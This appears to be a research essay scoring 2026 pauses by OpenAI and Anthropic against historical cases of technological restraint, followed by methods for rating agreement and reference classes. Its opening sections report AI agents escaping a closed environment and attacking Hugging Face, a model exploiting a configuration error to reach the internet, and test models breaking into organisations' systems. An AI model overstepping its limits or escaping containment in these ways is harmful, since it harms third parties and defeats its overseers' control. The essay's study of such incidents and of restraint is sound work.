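In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

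OpenAI gave a second reason for the slowdown on 7 August. It said that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and that its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was already slowing research. Given that timing, the incident probably started the slowdown, and the company's rule prolonged it. A causal share of 50–80 percentage points seems reasonable for the incident in the two-week pause, and perhaps 20–50 for the rule in the longer hold on Astra.

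It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. The company writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives a figure only for its new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described this as 20% more computing power, which makes it sound like an increase across the whole company. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI didn't answer when journalists asked when the two weeks had begun. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning about the model's hacking ability.

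On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet.

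METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later called the cancellation a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), so customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

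### Anthropic's halted tests and delayed training

In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In mid-August the company maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

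The two statements are compatible, because a company can suspend dangerous tests without suspending the model. They also show that little had stopped, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The break-ins were very probably the main cause of the halt, with a causal share of perhaps 50–80 points. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost.

A larger delay followed in the autumn. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Smaller research projects continued,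 and he expects them to make up some of the lost time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic would give up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over China.

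Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, and even this very sceptical critic accepts that there was some delay. But a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been planning to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. The prospectus doesn't rule this out, and if so, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks.

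### The scores

Each training pause covers only the work that the company stopped. The scores are as of December 2026.

| Episode | Stage | Coverage | Duration | Temptation | Compliance | Total | What rests only on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | None | That OpenAI was not training GPT-5 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | None | That its models never became dangerous enough to require a pause |
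| OpenAI's August pause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1–4 | 6–9 | What stopped, for how long and at what cost |
| OpenAI's September pause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1–4 | 6–9 | What stopped, and that the repairs worked |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | The detailed test results |
| Anthropic's halted tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–6 | What stopped and for how long |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 3 | 0 | 0+ | 2 | 2–4 | 7–9 | The original start date, and that pretraining has not begun |

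None of these episodes could score more than 9, the same as the American halt to weather modification in war. They lose eight points on coverage and duration alone. The training pauses score 2 for temptation because time is valuable in a close race, but neither company seems to have risked its survival. GPT-6.1 Astra scores 1 for temptation because OpenAI still had Astra to sell.

The compliance ranges are wide because there are no outside checks on training. A withheld release is easier to check, since any customer can see that the model isn't for sale. The range for Anthropic's delay starts at 2 instead of 1 because of the prospectus.

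### From weeks to years

The causes of OpenAI's August pause can be compared with two forms of future restraint: a pause of a few weeks by another American AI company after its own incident, and the ten-year ban on large training runs by the United States and China that the historical cases were scored against. The weights are again one rater's judgement.

| Cause | Weight | Match for a short company pause | Match for a ten-year ban |
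|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own agents had just caused harm | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The company could restart whenever it was satisfied | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Its own rules called for a slowdown | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Staff and outsiders were pressing for caution | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

When rated for the ban, the August pause scores slightly below the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 0.3, even though the pause concerned AI and the treaty didn't. The freedom to restart may also have been a necessary cause of the pause, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI stopping in August if that had meant stopping until 2036. If the rater treats it as necessary, the cap reduces the pause's score for the ban to 0.

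A company also loses more ground in a longer pause. It can stop for six weeks, lose part of its lead, and still be near the front. A ten-year ban is about 87 times as long, and a company that stopped alone for that long would leave the field to its rivals. Anthropic cited this danger when it dropped its pledge.

A longer halt would therefore need rivals to stop together, and people inside the companies have been asking for something like this. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press reports collected by The AI Daily Brief. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors.

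Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Laboratories would agree not to let their models exceed a common level of ability until they could monitor them better. One measure he suggests is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. But Exame notes that each company tests on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. If laboratories can't agree on a measure, they can't tell whether a rival has exceeded the limit.

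On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but they named no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. By early December, none of these calls had produced an agreement between rivals to stop anything.

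Even modest checks have been difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither has fully done so, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a mild form of the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, and it has arisen even between American companies and evaluators they invited. The companies would presumably resist Chinese inspectors much more.

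### Early practice or ordinary product safety

Some of what the companies did looks like practice for stronger restraint. OpenAI had to decide which work to stop, who could stop it and under what conditions it could resume. Its staff must now pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as a first step towards the kind of limit Amodei wants in law. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was also short, but the rules that came out of it lasted far longer.

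The other reading is that these companies behaved like an airline that grounds a faulty aircraft. The airline wants to fly again as soon as possible, and nobody thinks it might give up flying. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that all the August measures were meant to prevent another Hugging Face incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI's newsletter about the slowdown, also announced the company's part in a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. In September, while Altman was discussing a pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slowing down may also have had practical benefits.

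Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. We can't learn much from that, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

The product-safety reading fits the summer pauses better. Both companies stopped the activities that had just embarrassed them, then resumed once they thought they had fixed the problem. Anthropic's autumn delay is the best candidate for a pause that went beyond product safety, since the company says no incident forced it. The delay also came nine months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can pause briefly without a written pledge, and that having one isn't enough to produce even a short pause.

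The delay may face a harder test in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if the company's security isn't good enough by then. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model, Anthropic waits anyway, and outside evaluators confirm that pretraining has not begun, the temptation score could rise to 3 and the compliance score to 4, for a total of 10. If pretraining starts on schedule and nobody outside Anthropic can say what changed during the delay, the aircraft comparison will look about right.

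## How much the scores depend on who gives them

The scores for the historical cases and the company pauses are one rater's judgements. Another rater might disagree for any of four reasons, and more research would help with only some of them.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | One rater believes that the San Francisco researchers destroyed their uncertified bacteria at once, another that they waited six weeks | Research in archives, court records and interviews |
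| Different case boundaries | One rater scores the 1974 moratorium alone and gets 12, while another includes the later rules and gets 9 | An agreed definition of the case |
| Different readings of the scale | One rater gives temptation a 2 because the state survived without the weapon, another a 3 because its generals badly wanted it | Clearer descriptions of each score, and practice |
| Different views of what advanced AI will be like | One rater expects inspectors to be able to check data centres without learning secrets, another doesn't | Partly research on inspection, but partly only time |

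Removing the possible reasons one at a time helps show why two raters disagree. Both raters first score the case again from the same documents, then with the technology, the decider and the dates specified for them. If their strength scores still differ, they are probably reading the scale differently or trusting different documents.

Views about AI should affect only the transferability score. Two raters could agree about everything that has happened since 1945 and still give the Non-Proliferation Treaty different transferability scores. Inspection had a weight of 0.2 and a match of 0.5, and the small number of suppliers had a weight of 0.2 and a match of 1, for a total of 0.3. A rater who is optimistic about inspection would raise its match to 1, which gives 0.4. A rater who is pessimistic about inspection and also expects chip-making to spread might use matches of 0 and 0.5, which gives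 0.1.

### Which states tried to build nuclear weapons

Even a basic fact about restraint, such as whether a state ever had a nuclear weapons programme, can be hard to establish. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published a widely used list in 2004 and later updated it. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, explain how they compiled another. Excluding Germany and Japan during the Second World War, each list has nineteen states that pursued nuclear weapons, but only sixteen states are on both.

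| State | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Pursued, 1961–73 | No programme of its own |
| Egypt | Pursued, 1965–74 | No programme |
| Libya | Pursued, 1970–2003 | Not on the list |
| Sweden | Explored only, 1946–69 | Programme, 1946–69 |
| Yugoslavia | Explored only, 1954–65 and 1974–88 | Programme, 1953–63 and 1982–87 |
| Romania | Explored only, 1985–90 | Programme, 1981–89 |

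Much of this disagreement is about definitions. For Singh and Way, a state explores the option when its leaders authorise a study of it or link nuclear research to the defence agencies, and pursues it only when it makes an explicit effort to get a weapon. Jo and Gartzke count a programme from the year in which the country's highest decision-maker authorised it. They leave out Australia because it was taking part in a British project. They accept that Egypt had nuclear ambitions, but leave it out because it never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

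Whether Egypt belongs on the list of restraint cases depends on why it stopped pursuing the bomb after nine years. If it stopped because it couldn't get a reactor, it may not have held back at all.

Other differences are about facts, because governments hide these programmes. Where a state never declared one, Jo and Gartzke start from the year when its suspicious activity noticeably increased. They date Iraq's programme from 1973 to 2002, while Singh and Way have Iraq pursuing a weapon only from 1982 to 1995. Opening the archives could settle some of these dates. Careful rules also don't prevent mistakes. Jo and Gartzke's entry on Yugoslavia gives the starting year as 1948 in the heading but 1953 in the text.

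In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Bleek tried to build agreement by giving reasons for each of his codings, noting plausible alternatives and listing where he differs from other scholars. The summary on Harvard's website gives 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons. A copy on another site gives 16 launches, so one of the two figures is presumably a slip or a correction.

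The choice of definition matters much more than that. Of the 31 states that explored nuclear weapons, 21 (68%) never acquired them. Of the 17 that launched programmes, 7 (41%) never did. Neither figure is quite a rate of restraint, since some states stopped only because others forced them to. But both are accurate, so someone could make restraint look common or rare by choosing which one to report.

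Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticise the statistical research on nuclear weapons partly because researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under different codings, even though the dates on which programmes began and ended are ambiguous. CSIS adds that there are so few cases that small changes can reverse a result.

When researchers do check, the results vary. One study tested how well American intelligence agencies predicted which countries would seek nuclear weapons. By Singh and Way's codings, about 78% of the predictions from 1957 to 1966 were right. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports 75% with Bleek's codings, so the conclusion hardly changes. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-examined a claim that the country with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis.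 After correcting errors in the data, they found that the claim was extremely sensitive to how its author had coded his variables. There seems to be no way to know in advance whether a finding depends on the codings, so the only remedy is to recalculate it with other people's codings.

The dispute may matter less for a single strength score. Sweden gets 3 for stage whether it had a full programme or only explored one, because it stopped before producing a weapon. If it was only exploring, its temptation score might drop from 2 to 1, which would reduce its total from 13 to 12.

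### Did Japan give up the gun?

The dispute over firearms in Japan changes the score far more. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades armies there were using them on a large scale. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that Japan then chose to return to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Maas's entry for a 250-year ban on firearms is based on this account.

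Many historians of Japan reject the claim that the country gave up guns. The shogunate and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on learning to shoot. David Howell, who has studied firearms in Tokugawa villages, describes farmers using them to protect crops from wild animals. On this reading, armies used few guns because there were hardly any wars. The shogunate controlled who could have guns but didn't try to rid the country of them.

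| Component | Perrin's reading | His critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 2: smiths could make guns, but armies gave them up | 0: the authorities only attached conditions to owning and making them |
| Coverage | 4: the policy reached all the lords | 4: the conditions applied throughout the country |
| Duration | 4: more than two centuries | 4: more than two centuries |
| Temptation | 2: guns won battles, but Japan was at peace and few foreigners threatened it | 0: the shogunate kept its own guns and was safer if its rivals had few |
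| Compliance | 3: no lord is known to have rearmed on a large scale | 2: some people kept unregistered guns |
| Total | 15 | None, because stage is 0 |

Japan ties with the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the highest total of any case scored here if we accept Perrin's account. On his critics' account, it gets no total and no longer clearly passes the test of whether somebody decided to hold back.

Part of the dispute is about facts that historians can check, such as how many guns were in the armouries in 1700 and how many new ones the shogunate ordered. The evidence that guns survived in large numbers makes the critics more convincing, at least against the claim that Japan abandoned guns. Another part is about what the case covers. A rater could accept that thousands of farmers had guns and still argue that the lords had given up gun warfare against each other. That is a smaller, different case,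 and the rater would have to show that the lords were holding back and not simply at peace.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give the same answer. This is too generous, because they would sometimes agree even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

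A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters decide whether each of ten cases was strong restraint. Anna says yes to five and Ben to six. They both say yes to four cases and no to three, so they agree on seven. If they had given the same numbers of yeses and noes at random, both would have said yes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and no 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. Chance alone therefore gives agreement on five cases out of ten, and

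κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Anna and Ben's agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. With only ten cases, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of almost 60 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anything from no agreement beyond chance to nearly perfect agreement. With a hundred cases and the same proportions, the range would be roughly 20% to 60%.

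Kappa also depends on which cases the raters consider. Singh and Way name 25 states that at least explored the bomb. The two nuclear lists agree that 16 of these states pursued it and three did not, which is 76% agreement. Each list counts 19 of the 25 as having pursued it, so chance agreement is about 64% and kappa is only 0.34. Kappa rises to 0.82 if we add the 167 other countries in Jo and Gartzke's data on nuclear capability, all of which both lists treat as having no programme after the war. The lists still disagree about the same six states, but the total now includes many countries, such as the Maldives, that were never likely to cause a dispute.

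A test that includes many easy cases can make a vague scale look reliable, so anyone testing ratings of restraint should use serious candidates and publish the list of cases.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This doesn't suit a scale from 0 to 4, where a 3 and a 4 are much closer than a 0 and a 4. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse disagreements. Its simplest form divides the average gap between the two raters' scores by the average gap that chance would produce, then subtracts the result from 1.

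Suppose two raters score the same ten cases from 0 to 4, and each uses every score twice. By chance alone, their scores would differ by 1.6 points on average. If they agree on five cases, differ by one point on four and by two points on one, the average gap is 0.6 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/1.6 = 0.63. If the five disagreements added up to 12 points instead of 6, the average gap would be 1.2 and weighted kappa would fall to 0.25. Ordinary kappa is 0.38 in both situations.

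It seems best to calculate weighted kappa for each component separately, because a low figure for one component shows which description needs rewriting.

### How raters can agree and still be wrong

High agreement shows that raters use the scale in the same way, but not that their scores are right. Two raters who had read only Perrin might both give Japan a 15. In 1978, two raters might both have given the Soviet Union a high mark for complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was secretly breaking.

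Experts often copy one another, and they can share an error even when they don't. According to Middlebury, the institute where Bleek worked, earlier drafts of his codings had circulated among scholars for several years before he published them. Another scholar's list may therefore match his partly because that scholar had seen the drafts. Researchers also test new methods against existing lists. PNNL, an American government laboratory, used merged datasets of this kind to validate a model of nuclear proliferation. A model that passes such a test has reproduced the datasets, including any mistakes in them.

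The best way to check accuracy is to return to the original evidence. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years doing this with a standard record of conflicts between states, and reported the results in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 cases, more than a tenth of the total, because they could find no military incident or because the dispute was already in the data under another entry. They couldn't identify 19 cases in the historical record. Comparing two people's codings would not have revealed these errors if both had started from the same list of disputes.

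A scale may also measure the wrong thing. In a comparison of three datasets of political regimes, Wilson distinguishes whether a measure classifies cases adequately from whether it captures the concept researchers have in mind. Raters could agree perfectly on how many years a ban lasted, but their agreement would be of little use if duration has little to do with how hard it was to hold back.

### Safeguards

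Written descriptions of each score, often called anchors, are the obvious place to start, and they work better with examples and reasons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, set out general rules for deciding which states were allies or adversaries, then explain their decision in each case, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. The descriptions also need testing before the actual scoring begins. Raters could all score the same few practice cases, compare their answers and rewrite any description they had interpreted differently.

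V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates democracy around the world, tries to get at least five experts to answer each question that calls for judgement, and asks how confident they are. Many of them also rate short descriptions of invented countries. Because everyone has the same information about an invented country, a difference in scores suggests that one expert is stricter than another. V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in strictness and publishes a range around each estimate.

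People rating restraint could use invented cases to check whether they read the scale the same way, without any statistics. One such case might read: "A government cancels a finished weapon that its generals wanted. No rival has one, and nobody inspects." If one rater gives this a 1 for temptation and another gives it a 3, they are reading the scale differently, and more research on a real case such as Sweden won't resolve that difference.

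Raters should also score alone before any discussion. Once a senior historian announces a 4, the others' scores are no longer independent evidence, and a kappa calculated afterwards partly measures how persuasive the historian was. Discussion is still valuable later. *The Analyst's Dilemma*, an account of work in a university research laboratory, describes several people writing the same case study of nuclear proliferation from the same sources and then reconciling their interpretations. Raters should keep both sets of scores, from before and after the discussion.

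Hindsight is harder to deal with. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to think that the ending they had heard had been the most likely from the start, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A rater who knows that Sweden never built a bomb may conclude that it had never much wanted one, and score temptation too low.

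One remedy is to have someone score temptation using only documents from before the decision. Forecasts from the time are especially helpful. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* lists seven countries that American intelligence repeatedly and wrongly expected to seek nuclear weapons in the late 1950s: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. These forecasts show that well-informed people thought even Canada and Belgium might be tempted, which is easy to miss today, but they don't prove that either country was.

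It would also help if the people scoring strength didn't know that the results were for a comparison with AI, since they would have less reason to make restraint look strong or weak. Other people could then score transferability. They should write down what they expect of advanced AI before they see the cases, so that they can't adjust their expectations to suit a favourite example. These precautions won't work perfectly, because scorers will recognise well-known cases such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a historian who receives a list of abandoned technologies in 2026 will probably guess that the comparison is with AI.

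Ranges are better than single numbers when the evidence is thin, because experts can be too sure of themselves. In the same intelligence forecasts, the agencies presented fourteen of their judgements as certain in 1957 and 1958, and only six turned out to be right. But a rater who always gives a range of 0 to 4 can never be wrong, so it helps to report how wide the ranges are as well as how often they overlap.

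The last safeguard is to disclose interests, as Harrison did when he mentioned that he had joined protests about AI. A protester might hope to find that protests work, and an employee of an AI company that restraint always fails. Harrison's estimates don't look especially inflated, since he gives protest as little as 1 point in the Swedish case, but readers can judge this only because he published them with his reasons.

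Disclosure doesn't remove the bias and may make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A better approach is to recruit both supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development as raters. If the two groups give similar strength scores, their views on a pause probably haven't affected the results much. If the supporters' totals are three points higher on average, the results should show both sets of scores, because an average would hide the exercise's most important finding.

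Little is known about how closely different people's ratings of restraint would agree. Maas doesn't mention a second rater in his comments on his longlist, and Harrison doesn't report that anyone else repeated his estimates. The scores for the nuclear, biological, genetic and weather cases also come from one person, so we can't calculate a kappa to measure agreement. Three people scoring the same thirty cases independently would be enough for a rough first test.

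## Drawing a conclusion from a table of scores

The easiest question to answer from a table of scores is whether a given kind of restraint has ever happened, because one well-documented case is enough. For example, in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* quotes the Red Cross calling this the first ban since 1868 on a militarily useful weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. This case shows that states can ban a weapon before it has claimed victims.

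Judging when restraint works is harder, because the rater needs failures as well as successes. Sandberg compares the two and finds that bans have tended to fail when many people wanted a technology and could develop it cheaply and out of sight, as with file-sharing software and recreational drugs. Bans have worked better when the technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. AI meets only some of these conditions. Its data centres are visible, but demand is enormous and no single authority governs both the United States and China.

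The hardest question is how often restraint succeeds among comparable cases, and most lists of cases can't answer it.

### Why a list of successes gives no base rate

Suppose closer research confirmed that 40 of the roughly 160 candidates on Maas's longlist were real cases of restraint. If actors had faced 100 comparable temptations in total, they would have held back 40% of the time, but if they had faced 1,000, the figure would be 4%. We can't calculate the actual rate from the longlist because nobody has counted the temptations.

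Adding a few well-known failures to the table doesn't remove selection bias. By a rough count, Sandberg describes ten fairly successful attempts to control a technology and six less successful ones. He chose them to illustrate patterns, so the resulting 63% success rate mostly reflects which examples came to mind.

*Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, in strategy+business, describes how an analyst checked the passenger forecast for a planned railway. Among 475 transport projects, he found 62 comparable railways, and forecasters had significantly overestimated demand for 53 of them. An investor can use a figure like that, but nobody can assemble 62 international halts to a technology to calculate a similar one.

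### The dispute over the reference class

Taking the outside view means predicting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the project.

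Kahneman could compare his curriculum project with other curriculum projects, but AI has no equally obvious comparison. A speaker in the dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain* objects that Kahneman generalised over things almost as alike as flips of one coin, and that his method doesn't extend to processes that work differently inside. The same objection could be raised against anyone who compares AI with both electricity and cloning. Such comparisons may still have some value, but the choice of reference class needs a causal justification.

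The most pessimistic class is the whole history of technology. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The strongest version, which Sandberg defends, claims only that people will be able to get any important capability when somebody wants it, even a single person, not that they will build every possible machine. Technical ability also becomes more widespread over time, so a permanent ban fails if even one determined developer ever succeeds.

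The conjecture is a serious argument against relying on a permanent ban but a weak one against a temporary delay, because it includes no timeline. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s that the workshops of his day could probably have built, but engineers didn't complete most of it until 1991. A ten-year ban on training larger AI models is likewise compatible with the conjecture. Sandberg thinks the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, and he wants protective technologies to come before dangerous ones.

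Suleyman's argument in *The Coming Wave* rests on a narrower set of cases, technologies with uses throughout the economy. He accepts that some societies held out for a long time. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out most foreigners, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all of them eventually gave in. His argument is strongest on incentives. When a technology is useful to almost everyone, those who refuse it fall behind, and restraint requires stopping many kinds of user at once.

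Some of his examples are doubtful. Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness. If there was no such ban, the later spread of printing isn't evidence that a ban failed.

Suleyman's record also mostly concerns the spread of inventions that already worked somewhere else. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent copying. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually doesn't re-form abroad. Countries that build nuclear reactors today still use types designed before 1970. A ban on larger training runs would target systems that nobody has built, so the spread of electricity is a poor guide to it, though a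 much better guide to what will happen to existing AI models.

Harrison would instead compare AI with technologies driven by similar commercial and political forces, since restraint has to overcome those forces. In 2010, for example, a German law extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies. The government reversed the policy the next year. Harrison also accepts that all powerful technologies may spread eventually, but asks whether that means in a year, a decade or 300 years. He cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who thinks that military and economic competition favours powerful technologies over long periods but leaves people considerable freedom over shorter periods.

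A reader of Harrison's survey replied that AI is more like the railways, because the expected profits could justify tens of billions of dollars of lobbying. Harrison answered that what companies actually spend matters more than what they could spend, which was fair in 2023 but may not stay true. A bigger limitation is that his survey leaves out technologies that spread without protest, so it doesn't give a rate either.

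In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that an outside view should also include cases in which scientific, political or legal pressure inside one country led to restraint, not only successful international agreements. This is a good correction to the habit of judging restraint by famous treaties, and it suggests more ways to intervene, such as laws that redirect investment in computing hardware. But most of these domestic cases are much better evidence about a national law than about an international halt.

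AI Impacts suggests another class, technologies that sound frightening. Governments ban few technologies, but only a small share of technologies sound frightening. Those that do, such as weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of medical research, often face bans or crippling rules, and these sometimes work. Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts found have lasted about 50 years, so they provide some evidence about a pause of a century but very little about one of a thousand years.

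For a ten-year ban on systems that don't yet exist, Harrison's class seems the most relevant, because it reflects the pressures the ban would face. But *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several outside views and weighting them. A rater could calculate the rate of restraint separately for general-purpose technologies, for technologies with similar drivers and for frightening technologies. If the three rates were 5%, 30% and 50%, reporting only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

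### Three ways to combine the scores

Once the cases are settled, the simplest way to combine the two scores is to multiply them. We could also take the lower of the two, so that a high score can't make up for a low one. Both methods need the scores to be on a common scale, which we can get by dividing the strength total by 20.

| Case | Strength | Transferability | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
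| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Heritable genome editing | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.3 |
| Reproductive cloning | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| Environmental modification convention | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

Taking the lower of the two scores ignores strength here, because the transferability score is always lower. Multiplying them uses both scores and sensibly ranks the successes by how encouraging they are. Neither rule can handle failures, though. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most relevant episode in the set, with a transferability of 0.8, but it has no strength total. If we enter 0, both rules give it 0, the same as a case with no bearing on AI.

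It is better to keep the outcome separate and use transferability as a weight:

Weighted rate of restraint = total weight of the cases that held / total weight of all cases

Suppose restraint held in two cases, weighted 0.2 and 0.3 for their resemblance to AI, and failed in two others, weighted 0.6 and 0.7. The weighted success rate is 0.5 / 1.8, or about 28%, whereas counting the cases equally gives 50%. The weighted rate is lower because the failures resemble AI more closely.

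The 28% figure can change a lot with a single weight or case. If another rater gives the last failure a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the rate rises to 0.5 / 1.3, or 38%. Leaving out one case at a time gives rates from 13% to 45%. The conclusion that most of the relevant evidence points to failure is more robust, because no change to a single weight can raise the rate above 50%. A report could reasonably state that conclusion, but not that restraint has a 28% chance of succeeding.

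The rate also doesn't show how relevant the cases are overall. Weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07 give 28% as well, although none of those cases would be very relevant to AI. So the rater should always report the total weight beside the rate.

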